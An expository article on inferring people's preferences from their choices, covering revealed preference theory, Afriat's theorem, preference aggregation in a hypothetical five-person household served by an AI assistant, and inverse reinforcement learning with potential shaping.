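# Inferring preferences from behaviour when an AI assistant serves several people

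## Preferences, choices and assistants with several users

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from evidence about them, most often their choices. Economists have studied it since the 1930s, and AI researchers took it up around 2000 as a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down in full. An assistant that serves several people must also turn what it has learned about each of them into one decision for all.

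In a hypothetical shared house, an AI assistant orders one meal every Friday evening for Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Elif from one of four places: a Thai restaurant, a pizzeria, a sushi bar or a diner. The assistant has a log of what each of them ordered on nights when they ate alone, and it can also ask them what they want. The five disagree, and nobody has told the assistant how to settle a disagreement.

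### Orderings and numbers

Ana's preference ordering is her ranking of the four places from most to least preferred. Suppose it runs Thai, sushi, pizza, diner. Logicians usually build such a ranking from one relation, "at least as good as". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), strict preference means the relation holds in one direction only, and indifference means it holds in both. Most theories add two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two places, Ana ranks one above the other or counts them equal. Transitivity requires that if Thai is at least as good for her as sushi, and sushi at least as good as pizza, then Thai is at least as good as pizza.

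A utility function assigns numbers to the places so that a preferred place gets a higher number. If only the order of the numbers counts, the function is ordinal, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 99, 5, 0 both represent Ana's ranking and nothing more. In a cardinal function, the relative size of the gaps also counts, so the two sets represent different preferences. Under the second set, Ana would hardly mind having sushi instead of her first choice.

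The usual method for measuring how much more Ana likes one place than another uses gambles, because a ranking gives only the order. Frank Ramsey pioneered the method, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in the 1940s. Suppose Thai has the number 1 and the diner 0, and Ana can have either sushi for certain or a gamble that brings Thai with probability *p* and the diner otherwise. The value of *p* at which she is indifferent is sushi's number. If it is 0.9, she likes sushi almost as much as Thai; if it is 0.4, she likes sushi much less than Thai. The method assumes that Ana weighs gambles by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The 0 and the 1 are conventions, much like the zero and the degree of the Celsius scale, so even if Ben's numbers also run from 0 to 1, his favourite may not matter as much to him as Ana's does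 to her.

### What people choose and what they say

The assistant's log is choice data, and an entry is useful only if it records both the place a person ordered from and the places that were open. If Ana ordered from the Thai restaurant on a night when nothing else delivered, her order is evidence that she was hungry, but little evidence that she prefers that restaurant to others. A preference ordering rationalises her choices if it ranks each observed choice at least as high as every other option available at the time.

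A revealed preference is one that a person's choices suggest, and a stated preference is one that the person reports. *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes observing real choices from asking about hypothetical ones. A common criticism of asking is that people often don't do what they say they would. But asking can cover options that are missing from the record of a person's choices. For example, Ben can say what he thinks of sushi even if he has never ordered it.

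Choices can also be misleading evidence of what people prefer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that observes a user taking Doritos whenever they are available. The user might prefer healthier food but give in to habit, in which case the obvious inference, that the user prefers Doritos, would be wrong.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured this kind of gap. Young adults scrolled through a feed of posts, and the researchers treated their engagements as revealed preferences. The participants also divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when a participant engaged with low-quality news but had given that category one coin or none. This method doesn't establish which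 preference an assistant should follow. Arguably, the coins measure what feed a person would like to have, while engagement measures what gets their attention in the moment.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports a more direct comparison between two AI agents, one working from people's written descriptions of their preferences and the other from their past choices. The researchers measured how often each agent's decisions matched the person's own. Both agents were worse at matching people whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory. The paper suggests that such people may have preferences with more dimensions, which they find hard to put into words but still act on, so choice data could have a larger advantage for them. However, measuring agreement with a person's choices favours choice data, since it would count choosing the Doritos as a success.

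People sometimes choose things to find out whether they like them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Similarly, if Ben has just moved to town and is still trying the four places, his first month of orders is poor evidence of how he ranks them, and for a while Ben himself has little better evidence.

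### Missing evidence and missing facts

There are 24 ways to rank four places without ties. Suppose the log holds two entries for Ana. With all four places open she ordered Thai, and with only pizza and sushi available she ordered sushi. If she always takes the best available option and her tastes don't change, the first entry cuts the 24 rankings to six and the second cuts them to three. The diner could still be her second, third or last choice. Her ranking is underdetermined, meaning that it exists but the evidence fits several candidates. One or two well-chosen questions would identify it.

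Indeterminacy is a different problem, because there is no answer to find. Suppose Chloe is choosing between a pizzeria and a diner and prefers neither. She might be indifferent, or she might not rank them at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a standard test to distinguish the two cases, which is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the pizzeria adds free garlic bread, which Chloe likes. If the two options were exactly equal for her, she would now prefer the pizzeria. If she still prefers neither, they were never equal, and philosophers call them incommensurable.

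The test has a limit, because Chloe might also fail to respond to the garlic bread if she has a preference but hasn't yet worked out what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how they could be completed. Sometimes reflection or more information would complete the preference in exactly one way, so it was only unknown. In other cases, several completions would be equally faithful to the person, or none would. According to Wang, most philosophers working on hard choices accept that some would stay hard even if we knew every relevant fact. A minority, the epistemicists, hold that choices are hard only because of ignorance. If they are right, every apparent case of indeterminacy in one person's preferences is actually underdetermination.

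The difference determines whether more data of the same sort would help the assistant. On a night when only the pizzeria and the diner are open, Chloe will order something, and the log will then contain a choice that looks just like a preference. Standard revealed preference theory assumes completeness, as Wang points out, so it cannot represent her actual state. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers generally use to align AI systems with human values for the same reason. People must pick one of two alternatives and cannot call them incomparable, and these forced answers can make a fully rational person look irrational. More comparisons of this kind would not help, but letting people answer that the alternatives are incomparable might.

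Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, call incomplete information "epistemic indeterminacy", another name for underdetermination. They use "structural indeterminacy" for problems that have no solution under standard concepts of collective choice, even with complete information. They found that current language models systematically fail to distinguish determined cases from undetermined ones. An assistant built on such a model might therefore report that a household has a shared favourite when it doesn't.

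### Why researchers turned to choices

Economists before the twentieth century largely explained decisions by the amount of pleasure that each option would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts and that social scientists should rely only on how people rank their options. Paul Samuelson, in a 1938 paper in the journal *Economica*, argued that this change did not go far enough. If introspection cannot establish how much utility a person gets, he reasoned, many will doubt that it can establish what the person is indifferent between. He proposed to start from choices instead. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in their survey *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write that a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when another was available "reveals her preference" for the first. This principle led to tests of whether a set of choices is consistent.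 Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, warns against treating revealed preference as one theory, because it is a broad programme whose versions differ sharply. Most economists kept the method without following Samuelson in doing away with mental states. An assistant has good reason to do the same, because if preferences were nothing but patterns of choice, nobody could ever take a bag of Doritos against their own wishes.

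AI researchers came to the idea through a more practical problem. A machine that learns by trial and error needs someone to supply a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of working out an agent's goals from how it acts. According to the LessWrong forum's summary of his motives, the reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly. The methods that followed are called inverse reinforcement learning. Driving became a favourite example. Abbeel and Ng observed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another, but an expert can demonstrate it by driving.

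Language models have not removed the difficulty. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) asked a model to design reward functions from extremely detailed written descriptions of what people wanted. These were often no better aligned than the ones it designed without a description.

### From one person to a house

The assistant has to infer each person's ordering from that person's behaviour, which is the only step discussed so far. It then has to get from several people's orderings to a single ordering, or a single dinner, for all of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a dominant approach in AI, in which a system serving one person should match that person's preferences and a system serving many should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The paper rejects both aims and proposes instead that an assistant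 follow norms that the people affected could agree on. Its distinction between the two cases is still useful for identifying the step at which a problem arises.

A formula makes the two gaps visible. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model an assistant with several users as choosing, among the actions that its rules permit, the action *a* that maximises

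$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a)$$

where $U_i$ is user *i*'s utility function and $w_i$ is the priority that user gets. Learning about Ana can fill in $U_{\text{Ana}}$. It cannot fill in $w_{\text{Ana}}$. Yang and colleagues take the weights from outside the model and, in their tests, fix the utilities by construction as well. That is reasonable for checking whether an assistant obeys a stated policy, as products with several users must, but it starts on the far side of both gaps.

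Now suppose that everyone in the house, including Chloe, has a full preference ordering, and that the assistant knows all five.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai | sushi | pizza | diner |
| Ben | pizza | diner | sushi | Thai |
| Chloe | sushi | Thai | diner | pizza |
| Dev | pizza | diner | sushi | Thai |
| Elif | diner | sushi | Thai | pizza |

If the assistant counts first choices, pizza wins with two and every other place has one. If it gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, sushi wins with nine points, ahead of the diner with eight, pizza with seven and Thai with six. Chloe and Elif can object to pizza because it is their last choice. Ben, Dev and Elif, who are a majority of the house, can object to sushi because they all prefer the diner. The assistant has everyone's preferences right, and studying the log further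 would not show which count to use. The textbook chapter from Stanford concludes from examples like this that the choice of aggregation method is "itself a value judgment".

The second gap isn't always there. If no two people in the house strictly disagreed about any pair of places, the assistant could rank one place above another whenever anyone did, and nobody would have grounds to object. Facts can still matter when people disagree. Learning that Chloe merely dislikes pizza while Elif can't digest it would change most people's view of the pizza result. But counting that fact, and deciding how much weight to give it, requires a view about whose losses matter and how to compare them.

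An assistant may be misled if it treats the house as a single chooser and infers one preference ordering from past Friday orders, instead of considering each housemate separately. The traditional economic model of household spending also treats a household as one agent with one set of preferences, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that the data frequently reject the restrictions it implies. Researchers turned instead to models in which each member has separate preferences and purchases result from some form of bargaining. Five housemates are not a family with a shared budget, but the same caution applies. Last month's Friday orders may reflect whose turn it was to choose or who complained most, and even a perfectly consistent record could result from Dev always getting his way.

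The rule for combining people's preferences also determines how much the assistant must learn about each person. Counting first choices requires only the five favourites, the points system requires everyone's full ranking, and the weighted sum requires cardinal utilities on a common scale. Some evidence is enough only for the first of these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who watches someone learn by experience and knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. They proved that the observer can come to predict the learner's best option but has no general guarantee of recovering the rewards behind it. When Ben orders dinner alone, the assistant needs to know only his best option. When the whole house orders, knowing each person's best option would let the assistant count first choices, but it would have no reliable way to discover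 that Ben would have been nearly as happy at the diner.

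## Finding which orderings fit a person's choices

### Counting Ana's orderings

Suppose the assistant doesn't know Ana's ranking and her log holds only two entries, different from the earlier ones. One night the Thai restaurant, the pizzeria and the sushi bar were open, and she ordered Thai. Another night only the sushi bar and the diner were open, and she ordered from the diner. Assume that her ranking has no ties and didn't change, and that both times she chose the open place she ranked highest.

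Of the 24 strict orderings, eight put Thai above both pizza and sushi. Three of those eight put sushi above the diner, so Ana's second choice rules them out. Five remain:

- Thai, pizza, diner, sushi
- Thai, diner, pizza, sushi
- Thai, diner, sushi, pizza
- diner, Thai, pizza, sushi
- diner, Thai, sushi, pizza

The two choices settle three of the six pairs of places and leave open Thai against the diner, the diner against pizza, and pizza against sushi. Ana's favourite must be Thai or the diner, and one more choice between those two would identify it. Thai comes first in three of the five orderings that fit her choices, but we can't conclude that it is 60 per cent likely to be her favourite, because her choices don't show how common each ordering is.

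Allowing ties weakens the result a good deal. There are 75 ways to rank four places if some can be equal, and Ana's two choices fit 22 of them, including the one that ranks all four places equally. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any behaviour, since a person who doesn't care where dinner comes from could have ordered anything. Repetition alone doesn't solve this, because an indifferent person might order Thai fifty times in a row by always tapping the first restaurant on the screen. To rule out indifference, the assistant has to assume something about how people pick between options they like equally.

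### Testing whether any ordering fits

Much of the work on revealed preference tests only whether a set of choices fits any sensible ordering. The simplest test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both. Ana would break this rule if she chose Thai over pizza one night and pizza over Thai the next, and each order meant that she rejected the other place. If she likes the two equally, her choices are consistent.

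The weak axiom only rules out conflicts over pairs of options, so a person's choices can satisfy it and still form a cycle. Suppose Ana chooses Thai over pizza, pizza over sushi, and sushi over Thai. No two of these choices conflict, but no strict ordering fits all three.

The generalised axiom is a test for cycles in chains of choices. Economists usually apply it to shopping, where prices show what else the buyer could have afforded. Buying bundle A when bundle B cost no more reveals a direct preference for A over B. If the buyer also reveals a direct preference for B over C, the two preferences form a chain from A to C. When a chain of any length runs from A to C, the axiom forbids buying C at a time when A was strictly cheaper. It allows buying C when A cost the same, because the buyer may be indifferent between them.

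Suppose Ben fills the freezer with curries and pizzas, and their prices change from one week to the next.

| Prices | Ben buys | He pays | Price of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry $1, pizza $2 | 1 curry, 4 pizzas | $9 | $6 |
| curry $2, pizza $1 | 4 curries, 1 pizza | $9 | $6 |

Each week Ben could have bought the other bundle and $3 worth of extra food. If he prefers more food to less, his first purchase shows that he strictly prefers the bundle with four pizzas, and his second shows the reverse. His choices violate both axioms.

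Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the generalised axiom is exactly the right test for data of this kind. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the buyer could afford. "Increasing" means that more is better, and "concave" means, roughly, that a mixture of two equally good bundles is no worse than either. The theorem also gives a way to construct the function. For each purchase *j*, with bundle $x_j$ and prices $p_j$, one looks for a utility number $u_j$ and a positive number $\lambda_j$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

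$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j\, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

The last part of the formula is how much more bundle *i* would have cost than bundle *j* at the prices of purchase *j*, and $\lambda_j$ acts as the value of an extra dollar at that time. At each of Ben's purchases, the other bundle would have cost \$3 less, so $u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$ and $u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible if both lambdas are positive.

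If Ben had bought the cheaper bundle each week, both differences would be +3, and the inequalities would hold with both lambdas set to 1 and the utility numbers up to 3 apart in either direction. He would pass the test because the other bundle cost more than he spent each week. Passing means only that at least one ordering fits, and in this case a utility function could rank the curries higher, rank the pizzas higher, or make them equal.

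Some features of a person's tastes can't show up in purchase data. Chambers and colleagues mention concavity as the famous case. If some increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, then a concave one does too, so a shopper's purchases can't show that they dislike having a mix of foods in the freezer.

Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson derived only part of standard demand theory from choices, that Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 with a stronger restriction, and that Afriat then showed how to build a utility function from finite data. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations they haven't observed. They usually choose a family of functions first and then fit its parameters to the data, so each prediction depends partly on the family they chose.

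### When more choices identify the ordering

With four fixed places and no ties, six choices, one for each pair, are enough to identify Ana's ordering. Ties require richer data. If the assistant knew every place Ana would be willing to choose from each of the eleven possible menus of two or more, and her answers were consistent, exactly one ordering would fit, ties included. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes this case as idealised and stresses how demanding its conditions are. An ordinary log doesn't meet them because it records only one choice per night, and if Ana ordered Thai, that doesn't show whether she would have been just as willing to order pizza.

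Chambers and colleagues studied cases with too many alternatives to list, such as all possible bundles of goods or all gambles over some prizes. In their model, an experimenter offers a subject one pair of alternatives after another. After each choice, the experimenter may adopt any preference from a set of candidates that fits all the choices so far. They proved that under certain conditions these estimates converge on a single preference, whichever ones the experimenter adopts along the way. If the subject chooses according to one of the candidates, the estimates converge on that one. The candidates must be complete and continuous, but they need not be transitive.

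One condition is that the experiment is exhaustive, meaning that its alternatives come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative and that it eventually offers every pair formed from its own alternatives. Another is local strictness, which resembles the garlic bread test for Chloe. Whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative very close to x must be strictly better than some alternative very close to y. This rules out total indifference, because every tie must break under some small change. It also means that any two different candidates rank at least one pair in the experiment differently, so a wrong candidate will eventually fail to match the person's choices.

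The set of candidates must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of candidates can't converge on a preference outside the set. Without this condition, the result fails. Suppose the alternatives are portions of a pizza, from 0 to 1, and the subject always prefers the larger portion. The experimenter offers many portions but never exactly zero. After any finite number of choices, the experimenter can adopt a utility function that starts at 1 for no pizza, falls to 0 just below the smallest portion offered so far, and climbs back to 1 for a whole pizza. This function fits every choice but ranks no pizza as high as a whole one. As the number of choices grows, the dip moves closer to zero but never disappears. In the limit, the estimate counts no pizza as equal to every other portion, although the subject ranks it last. Chambers and colleagues show that if the candidates include every locally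 strict preference, estimates that fit all the choices can converge on total indifference, whatever the subject's true preference.

In *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the same work, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) avoided this problem by assuming that everyone prefers more to less. That is sensible for money and bundles of goods, but they note that it would be unreasonable for distinct objects such as school places, because everyone would have to rank them the same way. The same is true of restaurants. The options in a fixed list of four restaurants also have no close neighbours, so no preference over the list can be locally strict, and the theorem doesn't apply.

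The assistant could create neighbours by varying the price or the delivery time. If Ana orders Thai when it costs her a dollar more than sushi, she isn't indifferent between them, assuming she would rather keep the dollar. That assumption is much safer than one about Thai food. Even then, the assistant would learn an ordering more easily than a utility function. In the earlier version's results, every preference that fits the choices approaches the true one, but utility functions that fit them approach the true function only if the experimenter selects those functions carefully.

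An experimenter can recover a person's preference even if the person makes some mistakes. In a second model, Chambers and colleagues draw the pairs at random and let the subject sometimes choose the worse option. The experimenter picks the candidate that conflicts with the fewest choices, and this estimate also converges on the true preference. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the subject makes mistakes or on which pairs, as long as the subject is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. If the candidate set is simple enough, there is also a bound on the number of choices needed. This bound quadruples when the margin by which the true preference outperforms its distant rivals halves. The condition on mistakes is mild if they are slips. But the user of the smart pantry may take the Doritos out of habit nine times out of ten, even though they prefer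 the alternative, and then more data would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. To correct for errors like that, the assistant needs a theory of how the person errs.

### What counts as an option

These results all take the list of options as given. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed how much this list matters with a story about a dinner guest, which Dietrich and List retell. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest politely takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, the guest takes the small one. At home, the same person would choose the larger apple each time.

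No strict ordering of the three apples fits the guest's choices, because the guest first chooses medium over small and then small over medium. These choices violate property alpha, which requires that removing options the person didn't choose leaves the choice unchanged. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. In another of its examples, a visitor stays for tea with a friend when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the menu itself gives the visitor information about the friend.

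None of these people seems irrational, and describing the options differently removes the conflict. Sen's guest takes the second-largest apple both times, so the guest's behaviour fits an ordering if the options are "the largest on offer", "the second-largest" and so on. Ana may order Thai on Monday and pizza on Tuesday with both places open. That looks like a reversal if the options are "Thai" and "pizza", but not if Tuesday's Thai option is "Thai, having had Thai yesterday".

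It is hard to know how much detail to include in the description of an option. If the description of each dinner includes the date and everything else about the evening, no option ever comes up twice. Then no two choices can conflict, so every log passes every test, and the assistant can't use the log to predict what Ana will choose next Friday. Before her choices can rule out any ordering, the assistant has to assume which differences between dinners matter to her, and the axioms don't specify which ones do.

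### Whether preferences are more than choices

The example of the polite guest is also relevant to a dispute about what preferences are. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose, while mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps cause those choices.

Samuelson's 1938 proposal was behaviourist, and the best-known recent defence of that view is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). According to Dietrich and List, they hold that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. In an example quoted by the blog Noahpinion (2015), they hold that only a person's choices, not a physical examination, can reveal how averse that person is to risk.

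Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, which isn't a fact about pots. An economist could therefore accept only choices as evidence and still think they are evidence of something mental, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. They also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, and that the best theories of decision-making require preferences. This argument will persuade only people who take that attitude to theories in general. It also assumes that the preferences in economists' models are the kind of thing that exists in a mind.

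Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues against that assumption. Someone might drink coffee on most mornings for the taste, but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To represent this as one consistent preference, a model needs options as specific as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting". Thoma argues that people rarely have attitudes to anything so specific. They like the taste of coffee and they want to be calm, and these cruder desires explain the choices. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman read a preference as a person's judgement of which option is better, all things considered, but Thoma thinks this attributes far too much to people's minds. She would treat the preferences in a model as summaries of behaviour and infer the cruder desires from the overall pattern. People also choose out of habit, impulse or duty as well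 as after deliberation, and economists have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons. A behavioural reading covers all these cases without a separate psychology for each.

Beck, who sides with the critics of behaviourism, presents two standard objections to it. The first is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. In an example Beck borrows from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. The second is that nothing causes itself, so if a preference for the vegetarian dish is just a pattern of choosing it, the preference doesn't explain the choice.

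Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes to the first objection that economists must describe the options according to what the person believes about them, but argues that the preferences themselves can still be behavioural. That seems right, though it means even a behaviourist assistant needs to know some of what Ana believes. If she ordered pizza because she thought the Thai restaurant was closed, the log is misleading until somebody removes that restaurant from the list of options.

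Beck also argues that mentalists can have the generality that Thoma wants. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever process underlies it, so they don't need a detailed psychology either. Guala rejects both labels and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. Schipper challenges Gul and Pesendorfer by arguing that standard economics itself has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

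The dispute has limited bearing on Ana's five orderings, which imply different predictions about what she would order on future nights. Thoma counts what people would choose as well as what they have chosen, so she can agree with the mentalists that there is a fact about whether Ana prefers Thai to the diner and that the log is too short to show it. Only a behaviourist who counted actual choices alone would have to call the matter indeterminate.

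The two sides disagree about explanations that fit every choice equally well. Sen's guest might want the big apple but be following a rule of politeness, or want the host's good opinion, or have a complicated preference about apples in company. If these explanations led to the same choices in every situation, the view that Dietrich and List attribute to Gul and Pesendorfer would treat them as one theory, with nothing left to discover. Dietrich and List think there would still be a fact about the guest's motive, but the choices wouldn't be enough to identify it. They suggest using other evidence as well, for instance by asking the guest. But they don't think every such question has an answer. They point out that most economists see no fact about whether a person's utility is twice as high in one situation as in another, because the same choices fit infinitely many utility scales.

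An assistant has little reason to restrict itself to choices. Dietrich and List allow that economists might stipulate this restriction to separate their subject from psychology, but an assistant doesn't have that aim. Motives also matter more once it starts acting for people, because it changes the situations in which they used to choose. If it hands out the apples itself, nobody sees anyone choosing. A guest who was only being polite would now be glad of the large one, while a guest who dislikes having more than others would still want a smaller one.

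## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

Many choices matter mainly because of what they lead to. If Dev walks to the gym in the rain, an assistant that looks only at the walk might conclude that he likes getting wet. To learn what he wants, it has to consider where he is going and what he will do there. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward function from a whole course of behaviour, given an assumption about how the person chooses.

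Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

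### States, actions and discounting

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to the next state. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

In a small example, Dev is either at home or at the gym, and every hour he either stays where he is or moves to the other place. He gets a reward of 1 for each hour that he begins at the gym, whatever he does next, and nothing for an hour that he begins at home. He also discounts the future at a rate γ of 0.9, so a reward one hour away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward two hours away counts for 0.81. A course of action is worth

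$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step *t*. If Dev is at the gym and stays for good, he gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Going there from home is worth 9, because the rewards start an hour later. If he first spends an hour at home, the total falls to 8.1. The value of taking an action now and choosing well afterwards is usually written $Q(s,a)$, so $Q(\text{home}, \text{move})$ is 9 and $Q(\text{home}, \text{stay})$ is 8.1. At the gym, staying is worth 10 and moving 9.1. The trip itself earns Dev nothing, and its whole value comes from what follows.

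### From rewards to choices and back

To work backwards from choices to rewards, the assistant needs a behavioural model. The simplest one is optimal choice, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q. Dev would then go to the gym at once and never leave, and a single evening at home would refute the model. Noisy-rational choice is more forgiving. It makes better actions exponentially likelier:

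$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}$$

Here π is the policy, and a higher β means less noise. With β at 1, each extra unit of Q multiplies the odds of an action by about 2.7. In both places, Q is 0.9 higher for Dev's better action than for the other, so he takes it 71 per cent of the time.

This model has two common versions. Under Boltzmann rationality, Q is the value of an action if the person chooses perfectly from then on. Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so Q also accounts for noise in later choices. Both give 71 per cent for Dev. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms in the field assume either one of these two versions or optimal choice.

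Economists had worked on the same problem earlier, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to choices over time. In Rust's model, people always take the action that is best for them, but part of the reward is a private shock that the researcher can't see. For example, Dev's knee might hurt tonight. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, people's choices have exactly the probabilities in the formula above. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that dynamic discrete choice and the maximum-entropy version are the same model once their scales match. Both give the same choice probabilities for the same rewards, so a researcher couldn't tell from any amount of data on states and actions whether Dev stayed at home because of his knee or because he sometimes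 chooses at random.

Economists often infer rewards to predict how people would respond to a change with no close precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. AI researchers usually want a goal that a machine can pursue. Both uses require the reward to remain accurate in conditions that nobody has observed.

### Why one reward is never the only candidate

Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace Dev's reward with

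$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states that might come next. This change is called potential shaping. At each step Dev pays the potential of the state he is in and receives the discounted potential of the state he reaches. One step later he pays that second amount back, so over a long course of action everything cancels except the first payment, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every plan that starts from the same state loses the same amount.

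Shaping subtracts Φ(*s*) from the Q-value of every action in state *s*. The differences between these values stay the same, so an optimal chooser still has the same best action. A noisy chooser also picks each action with the same probability as before, because the common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the probability formula.

Suppose Φ is 0 at home and 5 at the gym. Moving from home to the gym now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5. Staying at the gym earns 1 + 4.5 − 5, or 0.5, and leaving it earns 1 + 0 − 5, or −4. The last column of the table uses a gym potential of 50 instead.

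| State and action | Original reward | Gym potential 5 | Gym potential 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| home, move | 0 | 4.5 | 45 |
| gym, stay | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| gym, move | 1 | −4 | −49 |

All three columns lead to the same behaviour. With the second, for example, going to the gym is still worth 9 and waiting an hour is still worth 8.1. At the gym, staying is worth 5 and leaving 4.1, again a gap of 0.9. But the columns describe very different preferences. In the first, Dev likes being at the gym. In the second, he mostly likes arriving. In the third, he dislikes every hour there and stays because leaving would be worse.

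### How much the choices determine

For noisy choice, shaping is the only source of ambiguity when the reward depends on the state and the action. The identification theorem, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021), applies to given dynamics and a given discount rate. Two reward functions lead to the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The cancellation above proves the "if". For the "only if", take logarithms of the choice probabilities in the maximum-entropy version, with β at 1:

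$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the overall value of being in state *s*. If two rewards lead to the same policy, their equations have the same left-hand side. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the rewards differ only by terms in $V_1-V_2$, which have exactly the form of potential shaping.

If we set V to zero everywhere, the equation gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probability. For Dev, that is −0.34 for going to the gym or staying there and −1.24 for the other two actions. This reward merely restates his habits, yet it fits his behaviour as well as any other. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount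 rate stay the same. We can also use it to predict what a person would do if an option were removed.

The scale of the rewards remains arbitrary. Van der Laan and colleagues set the noise level to 1 by convention, because observed choices don't determine it separately from that scale. If Dev's rewards were twice as large and his β half as large, he would behave the same way. His 71 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the gym matters more to him than Thai food does to Ana.

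Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. This adds a second ambiguity, because shifting reward between the possible results of an action doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. A result that never occurs can have any reward. They proved that, under both noisy models, these two ambiguities are the only ones. All the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the dynamics and discount rate don't change. An assistant that only has to help Dev under the conditions in which it watched him can therefore use any of them.

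The assistant can learn less about Dev's rewards if he always chooses optimally than if he chooses noisily. Suppose Dev also got 0.5 for each hour that he stayed in at home. His best plan would still be to go to the gym and remain there. But staying at home for good would now be worth 5 instead of nothing, which is more than the 4.7 he would still get by going back and forth every hour. If Dev always chose optimally, the log would look the same under both rewards, and the assistant could not tell which second-best plan to suggest. If he chose noisily, he would leave home less often under the new reward, and a long enough log would show the difference.

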